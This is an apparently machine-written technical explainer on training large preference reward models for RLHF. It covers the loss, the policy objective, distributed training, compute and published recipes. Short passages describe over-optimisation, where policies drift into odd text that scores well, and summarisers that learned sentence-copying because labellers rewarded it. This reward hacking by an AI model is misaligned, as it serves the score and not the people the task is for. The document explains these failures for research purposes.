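# Reward modelling at scale: how large preference reward models are trained, how their quality grows, and what they are needed for

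## What a reward model is and how it trains a language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The score predicts how much people would like that answer compared with other answers to the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots use these scores late in training, after the language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of well-written answers. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it produces during this process is called a rollout.

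### Why a network stands in for people

Reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error and needs a score for every trial. Having people score the rollouts themselves would be simpler than training a reward model, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered this prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead trained a network on a small number of human choices and used its output as the reward, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

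Language models have also been trained with far more rollouts than human comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected 60,000 human choices to train a summariser and ran 2 million rollouts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used thousands of hours of labellers' time to collect 64,832 comparisons and ran 1 million rollouts.

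The gap between the number of answers people judge and the number of rollouts is smaller in the best-known case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers ranked between four and nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, or roughly 130,000 to 300,000 answers in total. A single training run used 256,000 rollouts, so the labellers might almost have scored one run directly. But the same rankings trained a single reward model that was used for policies of three different sizes. Human scorers would have had to start again for every run, and the processors would have been idle while people read the answers.

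Ziegler and colleagues tested how well a reward model can stand in for the labeller it learns from. Their simulated labeller was a classifier of positive and negative reviews, so they knew its preferences exactly. A reward model fitted to between 20,000 and 60,000 of the classifier's choices trained the policy nearly as well as the classifier's scores did. People are less consistent than a classifier, so this result is best taken as the upper end of what to expect with human labellers.

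### Collecting comparisons

First, people compare answers, then a network learns to predict their choices, and finally the policy trains against the network's score. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, sampled summaries of Reddit posts from several models and had labellers pick the better of two summaries of the same post. A prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer make up a comparison, also called a preference pair.

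Labellers are asked to choose between answers instead of marking them out of ten because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments. Tests on synthetic tasks also showed that comparisons were almost as useful for learning. Comparisons are still noisy. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues employed agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after a screening test and detailed instructions. A training method therefore has to treat each label as fallible evidence about which answer is better.

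When labellers rank several answers at once, they read the prompt only once for many comparisons. Nine ranked answers, for example, give 36 pairs. But when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight separate updates. They stopped the overfitting by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. This also meant they had to run the network only nine times per prompt, once for each answer.

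### Turning a language model into a scorer

Judging an answer requires understanding it, so developers almost always start from a pretrained language model when they build a reward model. A language model's last layer turns an internal vector into one number for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the vocabulary, and those numbers give the probabilities for the next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace this layer with one that has a single output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, describes the standard version, in which the new layer computes the score from the vector at the last token of the answer. In these networks, the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the entire answer.

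The new layer is tiny. In Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model, the internal vector has 4,096 entries, so the layer needs about 4,096 weights. The other weights come from the language model, and training on comparisons then adjusts them. A reward model is therefore roughly as large as the language model it was built from and takes about as much computation to run.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

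The labels say which answer won. They contain no scores, so the training has to infer scores from wins and losses, and for this nearly everyone uses a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so it is convenient to write the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

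$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign turns this into a quantity to minimise. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

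$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the network gives one answer a score of 2.0 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so the network predicts that people will prefer the first answer 82% of the time. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or 0.20. If the labeller chose the other answer, to which the network gave a probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70. A network that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69 whatever the label. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.18 when the labeller agrees with the network's ranking and 0.82 when the labeller disagrees, so the correction to the scores is about four and a half times as strong when they disagree.

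The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same probability and the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Because both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss. A score of 2.0 for a recipe therefore need not mean the same as a 2.0 for legal advice. Doubling the difference from 1.5 to 3.0 raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred from 0.82 to 0.95. The zero point is arbitrary, and developers usually fix it after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

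The model makes strong assumptions about how people judge answers. It gives each answer one score, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. If half the labellers prefer brief answers and half prefer thorough ones, the loss can only treat the split as noise around one shared preference. The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between scores grows, but tired people make mistakes even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used the loss without this correction.

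### Training the policy against the score

The obvious next step is to adjust the policy until its average score is as high as possible. Done without restraint, this goes wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike anything in its training data, so a policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well. (A later section treats this failure, over-optimisation, at length.) The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

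$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\,(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's own answers. It grows as the policy favours answers that the frozen copy would rarely give. In practice the training program subtracts $\beta$ times this logarithm from the score of each rollout.

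Stiennon and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 and summaries of up to 48 tokens. If their policy doubled the probability of every token in a 48-token summary, the logarithm would be 48 × 0.69, or about 33, and the penalty would be about 1.7 points, slightly more than the lead of 1.5 in the example above. They use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

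This objective has an exact solution, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses it to derive a method that needs no separate reward model. The best policy is the frozen copy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because the rescaling removes it, so the arbitrary zero point does no harm here either. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a lead of 1.5 points multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{30}$, about ten trillion. At the exact optimum, even a modest difference in score would almost completely determine which answer the policy gives, so the penalty restrains the policy much less than its place in the formula suggests.

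For years, the usual algorithm for finding good policies in practice was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. It then raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer scores better than predicted, and lowers it if the answer scores worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change any probability too far in one round of updates. Ouyang and colleagues set the limit at 20% in either direction.

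The value function is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not need a value function. The policy answers the same prompt many times (64 in that paper), and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. This suits a reward model because subtracting the average removes the per-prompt constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. GRPO also works with scores from other sources. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, takes its rewards from a rule-based check of the answer and omits the KL penalty.

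In best-of-N, the policy produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This requires no training of the policy. The method is stable and easy to reproduce, and researchers like it for testing reward models because the results don't depend on how a reinforcement learning run went. However, the system must generate and score N answers for every prompt as long as it is in use, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation once, during training.

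### From simulated robots to chatbots

The three steps took shape over about five years. Early work by Christiano and colleagues used Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The reward model and the policy trained at the same time. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a good hand-written reward.

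Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the idea to a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters. Their summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labellers liked this, possibly because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted, and the field still has this problem.

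Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising the labellers more closely and using larger models, and they collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions from OpenAI's customers to produce InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

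The reward model used to train InstructGPT had 6 billion parameters and scored the outputs of policies with up to 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a 175-billion-parameter reward model and saw signs that it could predict preferences better. But its training was unstable, and reinforcement learning with it would have needed far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller model led to equally strong policies.

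### What "at scale" means

Later groups have gone back to large reward models with better tools. The non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the company SynthLabs added reward-model training to GPT-NeoX, a software library for training very large networks. In doing so, they defined large-scale reward modelling as work with "massively parallel models, and distributed high performance computing". By this definition, reward modelling is large-scale when the network or its workload is so big that many processors have to share it.

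Such a workload can come from the number of parameters, the number of comparisons, or the computation behind each judgement. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) increased the first two, with reward models of up to 72 billion parameters and about 15 million comparisons drawn from votes on a public forum, more than two hundred times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues had. A scalar reward model runs through an answer once and returns a number, while a generative reward model writes out a verdict, often after pages of reasoning, and can use far more computation on the same answer with no more parameters or comparisons. Extra comparisons add labour and training time once, whereas extra parameters and longer judgements add computation to every rollout that the reward model scores.

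## Training one reward model across many processors

The largest reward model that Wang and colleagues trained has 72 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 144 GB. Laboratories usually train on GPUs (processors first built for graphics) with about 80 GB of memory each, so the weights alone would almost fill two. Training takes eight times as much memory as the weights.

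### Where the memory goes

In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted the bytes a GPU has to store for each parameter when a network trains with Adam, the usual optimiser. The weight takes two bytes, and so does its gradient, which shows how to change the weight to reduce the loss. Adam also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, at four bytes each. A second copy of the weight takes another four bytes. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB and one with 72 billion needs about 1,150 GB.

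The second copy of the weights is needed because two-byte numbers are too coarse to record the updates. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000003, and Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate. Adding a step that small to a bfloat16 weight of 0.02 would leave it unchanged after rounding. The four-byte copy lets the steps add up until they are large enough to change the two-byte value.

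Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the network's layers, which the program uses again when it works backwards through the layers to compute the gradients. For a network of 1.5 billion parameters reading 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations take about 60 GB, against 24 GB for everything else. Storing only some of them and recomputing the rest reduces this to about 8 GB but takes a third more computation. Handling fewer answers at a time on each GPU also reduces the memory for activations, but not the 16 bytes per parameter.

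### Dividing the training state

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a full copy of the network and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients so that all copies make the same update. This speeds up training but saves no memory, since 64 GPUs store 64 identical sets of Adam's averages.

Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer, to get rid of the duplicates. At stage 1, each of $N$ GPUs keeps Adam's averages and the four-byte weights for only one $N$th of the network. It updates that part and sends the new weights to the others. Stage 2 divides the gradients in the same way, and stage 3 also divides the two-byte weights. For a network with $\Psi$ parameters, each GPU then has to store, in bytes,

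$$M_1 = 4\Psi + \frac{12\Psi}{N}, \qquad M_2 = 2\Psi + \frac{14\Psi}{N}, \qquad M_3 = \frac{16\Psi}{N}.$$

With 64 GPUs, this comes to the following amounts per GPU, before activations:

| | 8 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 128 GB | 1,152 GB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 33.5 GB | 301.5 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 17.8 GB | 159.8 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 2.0 GB | 18.0 GB |

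Stage 1 is enough for the smaller network, because 33.5 GB leaves more than half of an 80 GB GPU free for activations. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used stage 1 to train reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on 64 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. Stage 1 doesn't work for 72 billion parameters, however many GPUs are used, because each GPU still holds all the weights and gradients, which take up 288 GB. Stage 2 still leaves 144 GB of weights on each GPU, so only stage 3, often called full sharding, fits.

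Full sharding (stage 3) sends about 50% more data between GPUs than plain data parallelism does, whereas stages 1 and 2 send no more. In stage 3, no GPU stores a complete layer, so the GPUs must collect each layer's weights from one another just before using them and then discard them to free memory. They do this in both the forward and backward passes.

### Splitting the network itself

Tensor parallelism instead leaves the weights in place and moves the activations. It cuts each layer's weight matrices into slices, and each GPU multiplies the activations by its own slice. The GPUs must combine their partial results inside every layer, so they need very fast links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter network this way across two servers, each GPU reached less than 5% of its peak speed. Networks between servers have become faster since 2019, but engineers still generally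 keep tensor parallelism within one server, which usually has eight GPUs.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a run of consecutive layers called a stage. A stage passes its output to the next only once per group of answers, so slower links will do. The difficulty is idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first answers reach it, and the first stage runs out of new answers while the last is still busy. Engineers therefore cut the batch into many small micro-batches and feed them in one after another. With $p$ stages of equal speed and $m$ micro-batches, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle for a fraction

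$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

of the time. For four stages that is 43% with four micro-batches and 0.3% with a thousand. Reward models train on unusually large batches, for reasons explained below, so they suit pipelines rather well.

Engineers can combine these methods. Suppose an engineer divides 64 GPUs into four groups of 16, and each group holds one copy of the 72-billion-parameter network. Each copy is split into two pipeline stages, with eight-way tensor parallelism within each stage. Every GPU then holds a sixteenth of the weights and gradients, or 18 GB. ZeRO stage 1 across the four copies adds 13.5 GB of optimiser states per GPU, bringing the total to 31.5 GB. Full sharding would need only 18 GB per GPU in total, but GPUs would have to collect whole layers from one another, which this layout avoids.

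Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by expert. A layer in such a model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *G-Core*). Each token then travels to the GPUs that hold its experts and back.

### Keeping both answers together

So far nothing distinguishes a reward model from any other large language model. The first real difference comes from the loss. A language model can learn from each text separately, but the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the gap between two answers' scores. Writing $d$ for that gap, the gradient with respect to the network's weights is

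$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\Big(\nabla r(x,y_c) - \nabla r(x,y_r)\Big).$$

Each answer contributes its own term in the large brackets, and the two terms share only the factor $1-\sigma(d)$. In principle, two GPUs could each process one answer and exchange scores. But neither could start computing gradients until both scores were ready, so the activations for both answers would have to stay in memory until then.

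Training libraries keep the two answers in a pair together. NeMo-Aligner, an older NVIDIA library, requires each preferred answer to come directly before its rejected partner in the data file, according to NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by RLHF*. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes how TRL, the company's library for this kind of training, joins the prompt to each of the two answers. The prompt therefore goes through the network twice. For a 1,500-token conversation followed by two 250-token answers, the network processes 3,500 tokens, although the text contains only 2,000.

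NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* states that NeMo RL, the company's newer library, accepts exactly two answers per example. A full ranking of nine answers, entered as 36 separate examples, therefore takes 72 runs of the network instead of nine. If the library shuffles those examples, it also recreates the conditions under which InstructGPT's reward model overfitted.

### Finding the last token

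A language model learns from its prediction at every token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes how the standard recipe for reward models instead applies the loss only at the final token and discards the other outputs. In a pipeline, only the last stage can compute the score, and both answers being compared must reach it before the backward pass can begin.

That last stage does less work than in ordinary training. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and internal vectors of 8,192 entries, a language model's output layer has about 1.2 billion weights and produces 150,000 numbers per token. The reward model's output layer has about 8,192 weights and produces one number per answer. An engineer who reuses the division of layers from pretraining may therefore want to move some work to the last stage.

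The harder part is finding each answer's last token. GPUs process answers in rectangular batches, so programs fill the short rows with meaningless padding tokens, and the final column is then mostly padding. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on cultural propriety, reads the score at the last token that is not padding. A program that reads the score at the wrong position keeps training without crashing, so the mistake is hard to notice.

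Padding answers to equal length also wastes computation, because most answers in a typical dataset are short and a few are very long. According to NVIDIA's *Sequence Packing and Dynamic Batching*, padding can waste 50–70% of computation. Packing avoids most of this waste by laying several answers end to end in one row. In NVIDIA's small example, four texts of 3, 6, 2 and 3 tokens take up 24 places when padded, ten of them empty, but fit in a single row of 15 when packed.

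With packing, a reward model produces several scores per row. In that example the scores are at positions 3, 9, 11 and 14, so the program has to carry a list of boundaries through to the output layer. It must also stop tokens from using the text of the previous answer in the row. Otherwise the score of a rejected answer might depend on the preferred answer before it, which would be absent when the network later scored a single answer.

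The alternative in the same guide is dynamic batching, which groups texts of similar length. This works less well for comparisons because the two answers in a pair have to stay together, even if one has 100 tokens and the other 1,500.

For very long conversations, context parallelism saves activation memory by dividing a single text among several GPUs. Each token still needs information from all the tokens before it, so ring attention passes blocks of intermediate results from GPU to GPU in a circle until each GPU has worked with every block it needs. In *LoongTrain*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the communication time for a text of 128,000 tokens on 64 GPUs. With a common form of attention, the GPUs spent 1.8 times as long communicating as computing.

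Each token attends to the tokens before it, so the GPU with the end of the text would have the most work. Gu and colleagues note that Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training very large networks, balances the work by reordering the tokens. With four GPUs, it cuts the text into eight pieces and gives the first GPU pieces 1 and 8, the second 2 and 7, the third 3 and 6, and the fourth 4 and 5. The end of the answer is then on the first GPU, and code that tries to read it from the fourth will get tokens from the middle of the text.

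Scoring is simpler with tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism because they keep each text whole. *Tevatron Meets Megatron* (2026) trains rerankers, close relatives of reward models that score how well a document answers a search query. Like reward models, these rerankers take their score from the final non-padding position, and the same scoring formula works under data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. That list does not include context parallelism, but OpenRLHF, an open-source library, supports it for reward models and provides a ready-made command in its *Sequence Parallelism (RingAttention)*.

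### Large batches and few passes

A language model learns from about 2,000 predictions in a 2,000-token text, while a reward model gets only one label from two answers of that combined length. People also disagree about many of these labels. Each comparison therefore takes a lot of computation but provides only a little noisy information about how to change the weights. Averaging over more comparisons reduces the noise roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, so the gradient from a batch of 10,000 is about six times less noisy than one from a batch of 256.

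The benefit of large batches is less clear than their popularity suggests. Wang and colleagues tried batches of 2,500 to 40,000 comparisons on a network of 7 billion parameters, and larger batches always gave better results. But every run lasted 256 updates, so the run with the largest batches also learned from 16 times as many comparisons as the run with the smallest. The improvement could have come from the larger batches, the additional data, or both.

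Liu and colleagues switched from batches of 256 comparisons to batches of 10,240 and saved about 35% of the training computation, with no change in the final quality of their reward models. At the same time, they raised the learning rate for their 8-billion-parameter models and stopped lowering it over the run, so those changes may account for some of the saving. Large batches also have a practical advantage on 64 GPUs, because each GPU handles 160 comparisons instead of four before it has to exchange gradients with the others. Large batches therefore seem to reduce the computation needed for training without harming quality, but nobody has shown that they produce a better reward model from the same data.

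Developers also make few passes over the data, because a network with billions of parameters can easily memorise which answer won in each of a few million pairs. Memorising the winners doesn't help it judge new answers. Wang and colleagues used each comparison once. *CRISP* trained a small network with an ordinary procedure, making two passes over its data in batches of 32.

### Rounding errors in the score

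Bfloat16's low precision affects the reward model's scores as well as its weights. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so scores of 12.02 and 11.98 both round to 12. This hardly matters during training, because a gap of 0.04 means a predicted preference of 51% and a tie means 50%. It matters more when the finished model has to rank dozens of similar answers to the same prompt, because rounding will make some of them tie.

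The Bradley-Terry loss can make this worse because it doesn't keep scores near zero. Around 100, bfloat16 values are 0.5 apart, so two answers whose scores differ by almost that much can be rounded to the same score.

To reduce rounding error in the score, the published *model config* of a 340-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA forces the output layer to use four-byte numbers. This adds almost no memory use or computation because the layer is so small. The layers below can still run in bfloat16, and their rounding errors affect the score. Splitting a network differently changes the order in which the GPUs add up partial results, so the same answer can score slightly differently on 16 GPUs than on 8.

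### How much computation a large run takes

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token: two on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. Assume 15 million comparisons, with 500 tokens for each answer including its share of the prompt. That is 15 billion tokens, and for 72 billion parameters

$$6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{21}$$

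operations. In batches of 10,000, the run takes 1,500 updates.

The estimate is proportional to the assumed answer length. Wang and colleagues describe their 15 million pairs as about 30 billion tokens, or 1,000 per answer, which doubles the estimate to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of an H800's peak, training would take about 9,000 GPU-hours, or about six days on 64 GPUs. Recomputing activations to save memory would increase that time by as much as a third.

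This is a modest amount of computation by the standards of large language models. Wang and colleagues note that pretraining routinely uses trillions of tokens, and training the same network on a single trillion would take 33 times as much computation as training it on their entire set of comparisons. A 72-billion-parameter reward model needs many GPUs mainly because it doesn't fit in the memory of a few, and it needs them for days rather than months. The other engineering obstacle is writing software that can divide the network without mixing up pairs and scores.

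### Two published recipes

Skywork-Reward-V2 and WorldPM are the best-known recent runs with millions of comparisons, and their settings are similar:

| | Liu and colleagues (Skywork-Reward-V2) | Wang and colleagues (WorldPM) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network | 8 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
| Comparisons | 26 million | about 15 million |
| Batch size | 10,240 | about 10,000 |
| Updates | about 2,500 per pass | 1,536 |
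| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Maximum length | 16,384 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| GPUs | 64 H800 | not stated |
| Division of memory | ZeRO stage 1 | not stated |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues took their batch size from Wang and colleagues. The learning rate has a little independent support, because Wang and colleagues also tried values about three times lower and three times higher on a 7-billion-parameter network, and the results barely changed.

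Liu and colleagues considered networks of around 70 billion parameters, which they expected to score better, but decided against them, citing the cost of training and the practicality of deployment. By the arithmetic above, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters would have multiplied the computation by almost nine. The run would also no longer have fitted under ZeRO stage 1, so they would have needed a different way of dividing the network.

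### The training libraries

Most teams don't write this software themselves, so the libraries available limit what they can train. GPT-NeoX has one of the strongest foundations. It began as a pretraining library, and the reward-model training that EleutherAI and SynthLabs added can use its existing ZeRO, tensor and pipeline parallelism.

EleutherAI reports that GPT-NeoX trains models with 7 and 13 billion parameters 30–40% faster than TRL. The test used settings from the recipe for zephyr-7b-beta, a chatbot trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Like reward-model training, DPO learns from preference pairs, but it computes probabilities for every token and also needs the outputs of a frozen reference model. The result suggests that GPT-NeoX would train reward models faster too, but the test did not measure this.

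Another weakness of the comparison is that TRL ran with ZeRO stage 3, which sends 50% more data between GPUs than stage 1. Stage 3 may not have been necessary, since a network of 7 billion parameters takes about 39 GB per GPU under stage 1 on eight GPUs. Some of the difference could therefore come from that setting and not from the libraries. To check its DPO code, EleutherAI retrained zephyr-7b-beta and got an average of 63.5 on six benchmarks, against 62.5 for the original. This supports the correctness of the DPO code but doesn't test the reward-model code.

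According to NVIDIA's *NV Llama2 13B RLHF RM*, the company's NeMo-Aligner library can use tensor, data and pipeline parallelism for every part of the alignment process and scale to thousands of GPUs. The library's tutorial example is much smaller, using four servers with eight GPUs each, batches of 512 comparisons and a four-hour time limit. The resulting reward model picked the preferred answer in 69.57% of validation pairs.

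The newer NeMo RL has two backends for dividing a network among GPUs, PyTorch's built-in DTensor and NVIDIA's own Megatron-Core. NVIDIA presents Megatron-Core as the better choice for very large models, partly because the DTensor backend lacks some of Megatron-Core's optimised GPU code. But NeMo RL trains Bradley-Terry reward models only on DTensor. NVIDIA listed this limit for version 0.4, and it was still there in version 0.6, with Megatron support pending. A team using NeMo RL can therefore train a very large policy on Megatron-Core, but not the reward model that scores it.

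TRL and OpenRLHF are easier to start with. Both can use ZeRO stage 3, so a 72-billion-parameter network can fit in memory with enough GPUs, though this requires extra communication. OpenRLHF also offers packing and ring attention. Its published example for long texts uses DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens and splits each text between two GPUs.

### Missing evidence on the largest runs

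Reward models much larger than 8 billion parameters can be trained, but public accounts leave out most of the engineering. Wang and colleagues give the batch size, learning rate and number of updates for their 72-billion-parameter run, but don't describe the GPUs, how they divided the network or how long training took. EleutherAI says that GPT-NeoX has run on thousands of GPUs in pretraining and expects similar gains for preference learning at that scale, but gives no measurements.

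NVIDIA lists 16 GPUs with 80 GB each as the hardware required to run its 340-billion-parameter reward model, *Nemotron-4 340B-Reward*. A single server with eight of these GPUs would not be enough, because it has 640 GB of memory and the weights take up 680 GB. Training at 16 bytes per parameter would need 5,440 GB, or at least 68 of these GPUs, before counting activations. NVIDIA dates the training to between December 2023 and May 2024, but that range gives little indication of how long the run lasted.

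Training this model also did not require keeping pairs of answers together. Its configuration file specifies regression on nine attributes, so it learned to predict numerical ratings of single answers. It is good evidence that a scoring network of this size can be trained, but weaker evidence about training one on comparisons.

The InstructGPT team tried training a 175-billion-parameter reward model in 2022 and found the training unstable, whereas WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter run finished with much larger batches and a single pass over far more data. Either change might have helped, and so might a better pretrained network to start from. The most useful information still unpublished is a comparison that would separate these effects.

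## Reward models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model keeps the output layer that a scalar reward model discards, and uses it to give a verdict in words. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe the simplest kind. The network reads an instruction $c$, a prompt $x$ and two answers, and writes a single token, A or B, to name the better one. Training makes the token that matches the human label $l$ more probable:

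$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(l \mid c, x, y_A, y_B).$$

A generative reward model that outputs only a one-token verdict does about as much computation per comparison as a scalar model. Most of the recent generative models write out their reasoning before the verdict. Each token they write takes another pass through the network, and this extra computation lets them redo a calculation or go through the prompt's requirements one at a time.

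Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. Answer 1 is "About a week, peeled or not." Answer 2 is "Three to five weeks. Keep them in the carton, away from the door, and write the date on it." The reward model's output might be:

> Answer 1 is correct but brief. Answer 2 has useful advice on storage, but it gives the figure for raw eggs, three to five weeks, and following it could make someone ill. Helpfulness of answer 1: 4. Helpfulness of answer 2: 2. Ranking: 2.

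Here the helpfulness scores run from 1 to 5, and the ranking runs from 1 (answer 1 is much better) to 6 (answer 2 is much better). A scalar model would give only one number for each answer, such as 1.3 and 0.4.

A general-purpose chatbot can produce the same kind of output when asked which answer is better. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Unlike these reward models, the chatbot has not been trained on preference comparisons for this job, so its verdicts depend on its general abilities and on the wording of the request.

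A program that checks answers doesn't predict preferences. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a language model with 32 billion parameters, describes one such program, used for tasks that called for structured data. It gave a reward only if the output matched the required format exactly. It didn't check the content, so a well-formed but false summary would have received the full reward.

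### Learning to judge by trial and error

Most preference datasets don't include the labellers' reasoning, so developers who want to train a judge on written reasoning need another source for it. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis and a verdict for each pair twice, swapping the order of the stories the second time. They kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts agreed with the screenwriter, and trained their judge to imitate those analyses.

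Reinforcement learning can use the remaining pairs, because it needs only the label. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, a program compares each verdict with the label, and an algorithm such as GRPO makes the judgements that match the label more likely. This is reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, because the human label is treated as the correct answer, even though the finished judge will score answers that no program can check.

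To score Nemotron 3 Nano's answers, NVIDIA trained a judge much larger than Nano itself. The starting point was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 235 billion parameters, of which each token uses 22 billion. For each update, the judge wrote eight judgements for each of 128 prompts, 1,024 in all. The reward for a judgement was

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |h_1 - h_1^*| - |h_2 - h_2^*| - |r - r^*|,$$

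where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the helpfulness scores in the judgement, $r$ is the ranking, and the starred symbols are the correct values from the dataset. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise.

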